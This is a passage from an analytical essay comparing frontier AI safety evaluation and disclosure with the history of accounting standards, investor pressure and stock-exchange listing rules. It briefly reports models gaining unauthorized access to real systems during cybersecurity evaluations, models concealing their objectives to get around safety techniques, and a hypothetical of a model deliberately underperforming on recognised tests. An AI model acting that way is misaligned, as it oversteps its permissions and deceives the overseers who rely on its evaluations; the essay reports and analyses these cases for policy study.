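In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a way around much of this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The model reads a passage that was not in its training data and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. If it always gives the correct one a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, as if it were guessing between two equally likely options. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss.

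The measure needs no prompts, tools or judges. It also keeps falling as models improve, while an ordinary test becomes useless once every model gets nearly everything right. OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which is a perplexity of about 2.7 if the logarithm is the natural one. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) finds that, across the 13 models in OpenAI's data, the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. An outsider could hardly have seen that speed-up so clearly from test scores.

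Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they could monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then called for limits with safeguards before each step up.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw serious problems with using it as a limit. One is that each company measures loss on its own private code. Private code is less likely to leak into the training data and spoil the test, but it also means that OpenAI's loss of 0.76 would not be the same quantity as a loss of 0.76 at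 Anthropic. Only the rates of improvement can be compared, and only roughly.

His main objection is that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. The following figures come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article. The index is Anthropic's own measure of overall capability, and higher is better.

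| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which the index rates as more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan also argued that a developer could shift the loss by changing how it trains the model or formats the test, and that a cap on loss would push companies to do more reinforcement learning. "That may be a more dangerous path," he wrote. Companies whose loan contracts limit their debt are similarly tempted to borrow in ways the contract's definition of debt doesn't cover.

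Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still improved over time when perplexity was held fixed, at about 52% of the speed of the best open models (with a plausible range of 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, but he was unsure it would hold, because companies under a cap would put more effort into everything else. A cap with that effect would slow progress substantially, but it would be a poor guide to how capable a model is. Kaplan's objections are weaker against Pachocki's actual proposal, which allowed for other measurements, than against a limit on loss alone.

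Ivanov's method also points to a partial fix for the private-code problem. He could run open-weight models himself, so he tested them all on the same text, and his results barely changed between code, web pages and other material. Closed companies could do something similar if they let one trusted tester run every model on the same secret text. They would also have to agree on a unit, because models split text into fragments of different lengths, which means averages per fragment aren't comparable across models. Kaplan suggested letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, which would make such a test easier to arrange.

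### Money and double entry

Financial reports are comparable largely because they measure everything in money. A balance sheet can combine a factory, an unpaid bill and a pension promise because each is valued in the same currency, and an exchange rate converts a loss in marks into a loss in dollars. AI evaluations have no such unit. If a model solves 60% of a set of chemistry problems and 30% of a set of hacking tasks, adding the two scores gives a meaningless number, and no rate converts one into the other. Capability indexes put many tests on one scale, but the result depends on which tests their makers include. Perplexity is closer to a proper unit, but it measures how well a model predicts text, not how dangerous the model is. Testers can also report the dollar cost of running a model through a task, which would be comparable between models given the same task under the same conditions.

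Daimler-Benz reported two different results in the same currency because both the German and the American accountants had to estimate future costs. Since both results were in marks, the accountants could then measure the effect of their disagreement and show where it lay.

Accounts also have an internal check called double entry, in which a bookkeeper records every transaction twice. When a company buys a machine for 100 in cash, the bookkeeper adds 100 to its machines and takes 100 from its cash. What the company owns must then equal what it owes plus the owners' stake. This is why a hidden reserve can move profit from one year to another but can't create any. If managers put aside 40 too much, the owners' stake is 40 too low until they add the 40 back to profit. Outsiders also have their own records of many transactions. The bank has its own figure for the company's cash, and customers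 know what they have paid.

Nothing in an evaluation has to balance in this way. If a developer reports a score of 40% when a better prompt would have produced 70%, the report contains no discrepancy for anyone to notice. The closest substitute is to have a second team repeat the test or a reviewer read the complete logs. This can catch ordinary errors, as in the 2024 pilot, where disagreement between the teams led them to the fault in the software. These checks work less well when every tester makes the same error. If a model recognised all the tests and deliberately did badly, three institutes might report the same low score, and their agreement would make it look more reliable.

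Double entry has a similar weakness because it checks arithmetic, not judgement. Daimler's books balanced under both sets of rules. But events usually show within a few years whether a company's accounting estimates were right, such as when a lawsuit ends or a customer pays. AI evaluations get less of this feedback. The International AI Safety Report found that they often fail to predict how models perform in real use (cited in Tiedrich, 2026, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*). Developers can learn from everyday failures and improve the tests. But for the catastrophic risks that the new laws focus on, the event that proves an evaluation wrong could be the disaster it was supposed to help prevent.

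## Pressure from investors and lenders

A company that wants money from outside investors has to convince them that its figures are honest. Its managers know which customers will never pay and which factory is failing, but the people buying its shares do not. Suppose a market contains equal numbers of sound companies, whose shares are worth 100, and weak ones, whose shares are worth 60, and investors can't tell them apart. Investors will offer about 80 a share for either. A sound company that needs 8,000 then has to sell 100 shares worth 10,000, which costs its existing owners 2,000.

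Economists say such a company has a higher cost of capital, the yearly return it must give investors. If each sound share earns 8 a year, the company gives up 10% a year on what it raises by selling at 80, compared with 8% if it could sell at the full 100.

A trusted accounting standard can narrow the gap between what managers know and what investors know. It gives investors more detail and commits managers to publishing the same kinds of figures in bad years as in good ones. Investors place little trust in a company that releases numbers only when they are flattering.

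Companies that need foreign money have a reason to adopt an international standard even if no one requires it, since foreign investors are more likely to understand it than the local rules. At first, such a company has to prepare two sets of accounts, one for investors and one for its own government. This gives it a reason to ask the government to accept the international set alone, and a government that wants its companies to raise money cheaply has a reason to agree.

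### Germany's voluntary switch

Germany is a good test of this account because its companies changed their reporting before the law changed. Daimler-Benz published its two conflicting results for 1993 because it wanted American shareholders, and other large groups also began to report under US GAAP or the international standards.

In April 1998 Germany passed the Law to Facilitate the Raising of Capital. According to an English summary published by Mondaq, it let companies prepare their consolidated accounts under US GAAP or IAS, and its drafters had the needs of multinational businesses in mind. A listed group that used the option no longer had to prepare consolidated accounts under German rules. Each company in the group still had to prepare its own accounts under those rules, so taxes and dividends were calculated as before.

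The option lasted until the EU's requirement replaced it in 2005. According to the IFRS Foundation, 28 of the 30 large companies in the DAX, Germany's main share index, had already stopped using German rules for their group accounts by 1 January 2005.

Leuz and Verrecchia (1999), in *The economic consequences of increased disclosure*, tested whether German companies benefited from switching to IAS or US GAAP by comparing them with companies that still used German rules. Earlier researchers had mostly studied companies with securities registered in the United States and found little effect from extra disclosure, perhaps because American rules already required so much. German companies disclosed less to begin with, so an effect would be easier to see.

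Researchers cannot directly observe how much more insiders know than outsiders, so Leuz and Verrecchia used indirect measures from the share market. One is the bid–ask spread, the difference between a dealer's buying and selling prices for a share. Dealers who suspect that some customers know more than they do widen the spread to cover their losses to those customers. Another measure is turnover, because people trade less when they fear that the other side knows more.

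Both measures moved as the theory predicts. *The Economic Consequences of Increased Disclosure* (Sackley, 2002), a summary for investment professionals, reports that the companies that switched had spreads that were 35% smaller on average and daily turnover that was 50% higher. Price volatility, a third measure, did not change overall, but it rose for companies whose shares seldom traded.

These results are good evidence that disclosure made the shares easier to trade, but weaker evidence on the cost of capital, which Leuz and Verrecchia inferred rather than measured. The companies also chose to switch, and a company that is expanding abroad might attract more traders under any accounting rules. Leuz and Verrecchia adjusted for size, performance and foreign listings, but other differences could remain. Investors can't infer such plans from a switch that a company makes only because the law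 requires it, and the results of those switches have been less uniform.

A company's choice between IAS and US GAAP made no difference to spreads or turnover. Leuz and Verrecchia concluded that investors cared about the commitment to disclose more, not about the particular standard. Investors therefore gave German companies a reason to leave German rules but no reason to prefer either replacement. Some companies chose IAS and others US GAAP, and it took an EU regulation to make them all use IFRS.

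### Loans to governments and the pull of other adopters

When a government is the borrower, its lenders can ask it directly for accounting reform. When South Korea borrowed $21 billion from the International Monetary Fund in December 1997, it promised independent audits of its companies and consolidated accounts for its conglomerates. The loan led at first to stricter national rules, and South Korea did not require IFRS until 2011.

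Since 1999 the IMF and the World Bank have also published reports on how well countries follow international standards, with the World Bank covering accounting and auditing. These reports put pressure on governments that hope to borrow, but they also show the limits of that pressure. Ramanna and Sletten (2013) point out in *Network Effects in Countries' Adoption of IFRS* that the World Bank named weak enforcement as a key problem in nearly every emerging market that was moving towards IFRS. A government can adopt a rulebook quickly to satisfy a lender, but training auditors and building a capable regulator take years.

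Ramanna and Sletten asked why so many countries adopted the standards so fast when their courts, auditors and regulators had hardly changed. They proposed a network effect, in which a standard becomes more useful to each country as more of its partners use it. For example, a foreign customer can read a Ghanaian exporter's accounts more easily if the customer's own country already uses the same rules.

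To test this, they scored each of 92 jurisdictions for every year from 2003 to 2008. A jurisdiction scored 1 if it had done nothing about IFRS, 2 if it had taken a partial step such as convergence or voluntary use, and 3 if it required IFRS for listed companies. They then measured how much each jurisdiction traded with places that had already adopted the standards. They compared each jurisdiction with itself over time, so fixed features such as its legal tradition can't explain the result. They also controlled for the World Bank's influence, changes of government and the arrival of the big international audit firms.

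Countries moved towards IFRS as their trading partners did, and small economies responded far more than large ones. Among the smallest quarter of economies, an increase in trade with IFRS users from the 25th to the 75th percentile was associated with 46% of the move from 1 to 2 in a country's IFRS adoption score. Among the largest quarter, the figure was 5%. Trade with the European Union had an especially strong effect. In 2006 the head of Ghana's accountancy body said that the country "had no choice but to wake up and join the bandwagon".

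In an earlier version of the work, summarized in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Why do countries adopt IFRS?* (2009), Ramanna and Sletten found no evidence that a country's overall levels of foreign trade and investment affected its decision. They did find that countries followed others in their region. If a lower cost of capital alone explained governments' choices, the countries most open to foreign money should have moved first. Governments seem to have paid more attention to who else had adopted. For ties between pairs of countries, Ramanna and Sletten measured only trade, because data on investment were too thin. They also studied the benefits that governments expected, not those they received.

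For AI rules, this evidence is more encouraging about small countries than about the countries that matter most. A frontier developer that already prepares a safety report for Brussels can send the same report to a small country with almost no extra work, but it might delay its launch in a small country that demanded its own tests. So small countries would have good reason to adopt the EU's rules. Most frontier developers, however, are in the United States and China, the world's two largest economies. Neither depends on IMF or World Bank loans, and in accounting, economies of that size responded least to other countries' choices.

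### How much AI developers need outside money

The cost-of-capital argument could be applied to AI as follows. Developers need outside capital, and investors care about safety because an accident could ruin the company they own. If developers disclose their risks, investors can estimate them and will pay less for shares in a careless developer. That developer then becomes more careful so that it can raise money on better terms. The argument works only if all of these claims are true, and the evidence for them is uneven.

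The need for capital is the easiest to establish. On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft of the registration statement that a company must file before it first sells shares to the public. OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, disclosed its own confidential filing a week later, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that even Google, with its large advertising profits, was planning to raise $80 billion for AI.

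Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and began trading on 19 November. Its initial public offering (IPO) raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion raised in June by SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. OpenAI does not appear to have published a prospectus yet. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI had not decided on the timing of an IPO.

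It is less clear that this need gives investors much power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found from the prospectus that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. The company took in more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. But it had also promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power. Its cash and the proceeds of the share sale together cover about a quarter of that, and the rest has to come from customers, investors or lenders.

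Lenders may matter more as these commitments fall due. Some of Anthropic's agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand for its products. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that missing certain obligations could trigger defaults on others and force early repayment of debt. These are ordinary commercial triggers. A bank could in principle add a safety condition to a loan, just as it now limits a borrower's debt, but the condition would need a figure that both sides could measure in the same way.

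### What investors learned from Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus is the best evidence so far of what a frontier developer tells investors about safety. Its risk factors section, where a company lists what could go wrong, has 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing. In that section, Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Mills reports Anthropic's disclosure that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. One model found a password, used it to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and reached a person's private information. Anthropic told investors that it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. It also acknowledged that its models' abilities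 may advance faster than its safety measures.

According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. It also warned that its ability to measure their alignment (how far they act as their developers intend) may decline. For an investor, this is like a company warning that its bookkeeping may become less reliable.

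Readers of the prospectus disagreed about how frank it was. Mills and Nolan thought the warnings extraordinary. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. Both views are reasonable, because risk factors describe what might happen and rarely include how likely it is. Companies also have a legal motive to list every risk they can think of, since shareholders can sue over a material omission. The length of the list is therefore poor evidence that investors asked for it.

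Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. Investors wanted more shares than the company was selling, although they had read, or could have read, that its product might kill everyone. They may have considered the risks and expected profits large enough to outweigh them, or they may have given the risks no thought. The price alone doesn't show which, because nobody knows what the shares would have fetched from a company with a better or worse safety record. That comparison may become possible when OpenAI lists.

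Analysts who advise investors did ask about some things that bear on safety. Before the prospectus came out, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) scored Anthropic and gave its governance 8.0, with the widest range of possible revisions on the scorecard. The open questions were whether the founders would keep control and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in choosing the company's directors, would keep its status. Both concern who can restrain the managers, which matters to investors for reasons unrelated to catastrophe.

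### The missing common language

German companies could voluntarily adopt IAS or US GAAP because both already existed and auditors knew how to check compliance with them. An AI developer that wants to show investors it is safer than its rivals has no comparable standard to adopt.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups, has tried to fill part of the gap. Its *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft published in July, explains how companies can report on AI within existing standards, rather than proposing a new one. These include the sustainability standards that the IFRS Foundation's second board issues and their European counterparts. The draft uses their four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. A company might report which directors oversee AI, what percentage of its revenue comes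 from high-risk uses, or how its contracts divide liability between it and its customers.

This is a sensible place to start, since companies and their auditors already know the structure. But the draft lets each company choose its own metrics and does not prescribe any evaluation of dangerous capabilities, so two developers' reports could be as hard to compare as those under SB 53.

Current reporting falls short of even this. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies: the top 100 by market value and a random 100 from the next 900. It checked whether each company acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and counted a single public statement recognizing the risk as enough, even if the company said nothing about dealing with it.

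Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that the figure for the largest 1,000 is 62%, plus or minus about eight points. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. A panel of 272 experts had ranked concentration of power, racing between developers at the expense of safety, and dangerous capabilities among the most severe risks, but hardly any company mentioned them.

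The sample covers companies that were already listed in December 2025, so it leaves out Anthropic and OpenAI, which publish far more about safety than most companies. Still, the study shows that years of investor scrutiny have not by themselves led most large companies to say much about AI risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some companies may manage the risks well without mentioning them.

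Tim O'Reilly wanted to build the common language from the developers' own practice. He took American accounting as his model in an essay republished in *One Year Later* (O'Reilly, 2025). After the crash of 1929, the accountants' professional body proposed generally accepted principles, drawing on methods that businesses had developed over centuries to control their own finances. Congress then required companies that sold shares to the public to publish regular reports and left the details to the accountants. Banks began to ask borrowers for the same reports, and so did buyers of whole companies.

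O'Reilly proposed "Generally Accepted AI Management Principles" on the same pattern. Developers would share the measurements they already use to run their systems and agree on how to report them, governments would require registration and disclosure, and independent auditors with access to the companies would check the results. He expected investors' scrutiny to provide far more oversight than a central auditing agency could.

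In August 2025 his AI Disclosures Project still believed in the goal but admitted that the lack of a standard language for such a new technology had held it back. "We didn't get very far initially," the foreword to the republished essay says. The project turned to telemetry, the records that software companies already collect automatically on how their systems run, and to the technical protocols through which AI systems exchange data. Disclosure could then be built into the software instead of depending on a separate report.

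The change of plan fits the history of accounting, where standard-setters could choose from centuries of settled practice. Telemetry is closer to having such practice than safety evaluations are. An auditor could use telemetry to check whether a developer's monitoring was on last month, or how often its filters blocked a request. An investor would learn much less from it about whether the next model could help someone make a weapon.

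### Whether a lower price would change conduct

If investors did pay less for shares in careless developers, those developers would lose far more than they would from fines under the new laws. A 1% lower share price would have cost Anthropic about $800 million in its public offering, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

Some evidence from climate reporting suggests that disclosure changes what companies do. When the United Kingdom required listed companies to put their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe, according to research that Saeri and colleagues cite. But emissions have a standard unit of measurement, and companies can often cut them by saving fuel, which also saves money. Work to prevent AI catastrophes has no standard unit and does not often save money. The reports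 were also compulsory, so the example supports disclosure laws more than it supports leaving the matter to investors.

Shareholders who dislike a company's conduct can normally vote against its directors or sell. At Anthropic the vote counts for little. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely through a special class of shares, and letting them and the employees together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Selling leaves the company with the money it has already raised but lowers the price of the next share issue and the value of employees' stock, so it matters most to a company that expects to raise money again soon.

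Founder control can protect safety as well as weaken it, because investors may want the company to take more risk. Anthropic told investors that its success depends on having the most capable models. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's plan relies on using AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor who believes this has a reason to object when the company delays a release for more testing. Anthropic also indicated that it would slow down at the frontier only as part of an industry-wide effort. Managers who cannot be voted out can more easily accept a costly delay, if they want to.

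### Losses to the company and harm to others

Even well-informed investors with real power would consider only part of the danger from AI, because they care about losses to the company and much of the harm would fall on other people.

Accountants describe the difference as one between financial materiality and impact materiality. IFRS uses financial materiality, which considers only the decisions of investors, lenders and other creditors. Under impact materiality, information counts if it matters to readers concerned with a company's effects on people, society or the environment, such as governments and civil society groups. The European sustainability standards use both. Partnership on AI's draft defines both and leaves companies to apply whichever their jurisdiction or chosen standard requires.

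Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it began trading, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). Each year there is one chance in a thousand that its model causes $5 trillion of damage, so the expected harm is $5 billion a year. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $1.5 billion a year, even if the courts make the company pay all it has. A safety measure that removed the risk for $3 billion a year would cost less than the harm it prevented but twice what it saved the shareholders, so they could vote against it even if they knew every fact about the model.

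Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked in September how the lawyers would handle the risk of human extinction in the listing documents. An ordinary bankruptcy makes one share worthless but leaves the investor's other savings intact, so investors pay less for a share that carries that risk. Extinction would make all of an investor's assets worthless at once, so the risk gives investors no financial reason to sell the developer's shares and buy government bonds.

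Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that Anthropic's prospectus presents catastrophe, job losses and rogue agents as possible costs to Anthropic. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks from investigations, court cases and other reports, which also records who was harmed. They include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged and a Kenyan worker who labeled toxic content. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about harm to people who are not its shareholders.

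Anthropic has some legal basis for doing this. It is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' interests with those of other people the company affects, and it must report periodically on how it has served them. The balancing duty is weak in practice because only shareholders can sue to enforce it.

Partnership on AI argues that the two kinds of materiality are connected, because a company's long-run profits depend on its relations with society. This is true of many everyday harms. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice brings lawsuits, bad publicity and lost customers, which investors notice. Large funds that own shares in almost every company have a further reason to care, since a disaster caused by one developer would damage the rest of their holdings. But many of these funds track an index, so they don't sell shares in a company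 they think is reckless, and their votes achieve little at a company controlled by its founders.

The connection is weakest for the rare and very large harms that the AI laws address. Legislators could strengthen it by making developers liable for catastrophic harm and requiring them to insure against it. Insurers would then have to charge developers every year for the danger they pose to others. However, Anthropic told investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and possibly the whole insurance industry.

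## Stock exchange listing and access to markets

Investors who distrust a company's accounts can offer less for its shares. A stock exchange or securities regulator can go further and keep the shares off the market until the company reports in a form it accepts. A company that stays out of that market can report however its home country allows, but it gives up the money it could have raised there.

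The EU's 2005 requirement, the largest single step in the spread of IFRS, made using the standards a condition of access to its stock markets. Those who controlled market access in the United States and Germany had earlier tried other versions of this approach, with mixed results.

### The American reconciliation

A foreign company that wanted to list in New York or sell shares to the American public had to register with the SEC. Instead of adopting US GAAP, it could file accounts under another full set of standards, including the international ones, if it added an audited reconciliation to US GAAP, as Daimler-Benz did for 1993.

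The SEC took 15 years to require foreign companies to reconcile the figures in their annual reports to American accounting rules, according to its *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2007). In 1967 it began asking these companies to disclose important differences from American accounting methods. Later a company selling new securities had to reconcile its figures in full, but its annual reports only had to describe the differences in words. From 1982 the annual reports needed reconciled figures too. A company that issued only low-risk bonds could reconcile just its main figures, while one that sold shares also had to add all the notes that American rules required.

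The SEC wanted Americans to get the same basic information about foreign companies as about domestic ones. But if it required too much disclosure, foreign companies would not list in the United States, and Americans would have to buy their shares on foreign exchanges, perhaps with less information than the SEC would have required.

The number of foreign companies reporting to the SEC rose from 434 in 1990 to about 1,200 in 2000, according to the SEC's *International Accounting Standards* (2000). Having to reconcile their accounts to American standards did not deter everyone, but these figures don't count the companies that stayed away. Some of those told the SEC they would not follow accounting standards they had no part in writing. Others feared American lawsuits, a risk that changing the accounting rules would not have removed.

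At first, the SEC's reconciliation requirement did little for the international standards. A company that used them still had to reconcile its accounts to US GAAP, so it could save work by switching to US GAAP altogether. But the requirement also gave the IASC, the committee that wrote the international standards, a reason to seek the SEC's acceptance of them without a reconciliation. Companies that wanted to raise money in the United States would then have a strong reason to use them.

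### The agreement between the IASC and IOSCO

IOSCO's members are the national securities regulators, which control access to their markets, so it could tell the IASC what they wanted. In 1993 it listed the topics that a set of standards would have to cover before companies could use it to raise money abroad. Two years later IOSCO and the IASC agreed on a work programme to produce these "core standards". IOSCO said it would recommend the standards to its members if its technical committee found them acceptable.

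The SEC set its own conditions in 1996. The standards had to be complete, of high quality, and clear enough for companies and auditors to apply rigorously. By 2000 the IASC had finished most of the work, but the SEC's staff still objected to parts of it, such as an option that let companies raise the value of their factories and machines to current market prices.

They also worried about how companies used the standards. A former secretary-general of the IASC had surveyed 125 companies and found that some broke the standards and that some auditors failed to notice. The SEC's staff found similar mistakes in accounts filed by foreign companies and made the companies correct the figures.

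In May 2000, IOSCO's *A Resolution on IASC Standards* (2000) recommended that regulators let foreign multinationals use 30 of the standards when listing or selling securities in their markets. The exceptions were large, since a regulator could still require a company to reconcile particular items, disclose more, or use a particular option where a standard offered several. In exceptional cases, it could also waive part of a standard. The SEC could therefore support the resolution without changing its own rule.

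IOSCO's endorsement opened few new markets to companies using the standards. Accountancy Age reported in 2000 that all of IOSCO's major members except the United States and Canada already accepted the standards for foreign listings without conditions. The prospect of endorsement had mattered more, because it led the IASC to improve its standards. The improvements probably also made the standards easier for the European Commission to choose, and in June 2000 it proposed requiring them for all listed EU companies. The United States still required foreign companies using the standards to reconcile their accounts to US accounting standards until the SEC's *Acceptance From Foreign Private Issuers of Financial Statements* (2008) took effect.

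### The Neuer Markt in Frankfurt

In 1997, Frankfurt's stock exchange opened the Neuer Markt ("new market") for young, fast-growing companies. Without waiting for regulators to act, the exchange used its listing agreement with each company to require accounts under either IAS or US GAAP. A company could also keep its German accounts and add a reconciliation to one of the two, but few did.

Leuz (2000), in *IAS versus US GAAP*, examined 90 companies that had joined the exchange by April 1999. Of these, 43 used IAS, 43 used US GAAP, and four still used German rules, which the exchange sometimes allowed for up to two years. All eight of the companies that also traded in the United States chose US GAAP, so American listing requirements seem to have affected their choice in Frankfurt too.

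Shares on the Neuer Markt had smaller gaps between buying and selling prices than shares of similar-sized companies elsewhere on the exchange that used German rules, and they traded more often. Leuz found no significant difference between the IAS and US GAAP companies after adjusting for their other characteristics. These results match what he and Verrecchia found for companies that switched by choice. But Neuer Markt companies also had to publish quarterly reports and name at least two banks that would quote prices for their shares, so the accounting standards probably explain only part of the difference.

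The exchange checked that a company had chosen an accepted standard, but Leuz noted that no German institution monitored how companies applied it. Glaum and Street (2003), in *Compliance with Disclosure Requirements at Germany's New Market*, compared 200 companies' accounts for the year 2000 with the disclosures their chosen standard required. The average company made 83.7% of them, and the worst made 41.6%. Companies that also listed in the United States or hired one of the five largest audit firms did better. This may be partly because better-run companies were more likely to do these things, but it fits the idea that outside scrutiny helped.

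Deutsche Börse, which owned the Neuer Markt, helped write a study of the exchange, described in its *International Capital Market Experts Publish "Neuer Markt Report"* (2001). For the study, the law firm Shearman & Sterling compared the Neuer Markt with the American exchange Nasdaq and found that the disclosure rules were mostly comparable but that monitoring and enforcement differed. The firm recommended tougher penalties and more consistent prosecution.

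The market collapsed soon afterwards. Its main share index fell from a peak above 9,000 points to about 367 by September 2002, when the exchange announced that it would close the segment, according to DW's *German Stock Exchange Closes Neuer Markt* (2002). Technology shares were falling around the world, so bad accounting can't explain the whole collapse, but DW also described a wave of corporate failures and financial scandals. The exchange kept its requirement for international accounting standards in the new Prime Standard segment.

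### The European Union's requirement

An exchange could require international accounting standards only of companies that chose to list on it. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1606/2002* (2002) required any company governed by the law of a member state to use them for its consolidated accounts from 2005 if its shares or bonds traded on any regulated market in the EU. The EU reviews each standard before it becomes binding.

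*Preparing for the implementation of International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS)* (2003), by CESR, the committee of European securities regulators, estimated that the requirement would cover about 7,000 companies. Member states could delay it until 2007 for companies that had only bonds on the market and for companies that already used another internationally accepted set of standards for a listing outside the EU. The second exception suited large groups that had moved to US GAAP to list in New York.

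A company could still avoid the standards by staying private or leaving the regulated markets, but it could no longer list in Paris instead of Frankfurt to get easier terms. This was the main difference from the Neuer Markt. But the regulation required member states to ensure compliance rather than creating a single enforcer, and stated that investors' confidence depended on rigorous enforcement.

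The regulation did not bind companies from outside the EU. IAS Plus reported that the Commission proposed a system for these companies, under which it would judge whether another country's standards were equivalent to the international ones. If they were, that country's companies could use accounts they had already prepared. The Commission would examine each country's rules once instead of each company's accounts.

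### Hong Kong's changes in 2026

Companies listed in Hong Kong normally report under IFRS or the nearly identical Hong Kong standards. The exchange has recently widened its exceptions for companies that use US GAAP. HKEX, the company that runs the exchange, set out the changes in its *Listing Framework Competitiveness Review* (July 2026).

The Hong Kong exchange used to let a company ask to use US GAAP only if it had, or was about to have, a US listing. Subsidiaries of US-listed companies and companies with substantial US operations can now ask too. A company that delists in the United States may also keep using US GAAP, where previously it had to switch to IFRS or the Hong Kong standards. This helps Chinese companies that want to move their listings from New York to Hong Kong.

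The exchange still requires a reconciliation to IFRS or the Hong Kong standards in the listing document and in every annual and interim report. The SEC used to require the reverse, a reconciliation from IFRS to US GAAP. Auditors must still check the reconciliation in the annual accounts but no longer have to review it in unaudited reports, such as most half-year results. Some respondents objected that the reconciliation requires difficult judgements and that directors on a company's audit committee may lack the expertise to check it.

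At least 85% of respondents supported each of the three changes, but few respondents were investors. Of the 56 organizations that answered, 21 were law firms and only three were investment firms. One opponent argued that Hong Kong investors are most familiar with IFRS and that using it was worth the extra cost.

The exchange called the review a way to make Hong Kong more competitive, which shows a weakness of letting an exchange set the conditions for access to its market. Exchanges earn money from listings and compete for them, so they have a reason to relax their requirements. Keeping the reconciliation requirement limits the harm. But after a company delists from New York, the SEC may no longer review its US GAAP accounts, so investors will depend more on auditors and on Hong Kong regulators, who work with US GAAP less often.

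### Why the gates worked

The most effective listing requirements were hard for companies to avoid. A German group that wanted to list in the United States had to satisfy the SEC whichever American exchange it chose, and after 2005 it faced the same accounting requirement on every regulated market in the EU. Hong Kong's exchange, by contrast, has to consider how easily a company could list in New York instead.

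Many foreign companies thought the chance to raise more money or gain new shareholders in the United States was worth the cost of a second set of figures. The SEC's power depended on that interest, because it could do nothing about the accounts of a foreign company that didn't want American investors.

Whoever controlled access to a market also had to understand the companies' reports. The SEC had staff who read foreign companies' filings and sent them back when the accounting was wrong. In Frankfurt, the exchange could tell whether a company said it used IAS, but nobody was responsible for checking whether it did. Companies on the Neuer Markt followed the international rules less closely than their auditors' signatures suggested, so the listing requirement gave investors more confidence than it should have.

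### Three possible gates for AI

A stock exchange could ask developers for safety reports in a standard format, but it might ask too late, because a developer can now build frontier models for years on private money, as Anthropic did before its listing. In the 1990s, this was much harder for a company that needed tens of billions of dollars.

**The European market.** The EU's rules for general-purpose AI apply in all 27 member countries, even to free models, so a developer can't get easier terms by choosing one member country over another. Developers also want European customers, so two of the three conditions hold reasonably well. EU rules can have effects outside the EU. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the EU's privacy law affected company policies and government rules in at least 120 countries.

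A developer doesn't need the European Commission's approval before it releases a model, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict or withdraw one. This is closer to a stock exchange's power to delist a company than to its review before listing. China's filing requirement for public chatbots is more like that review.

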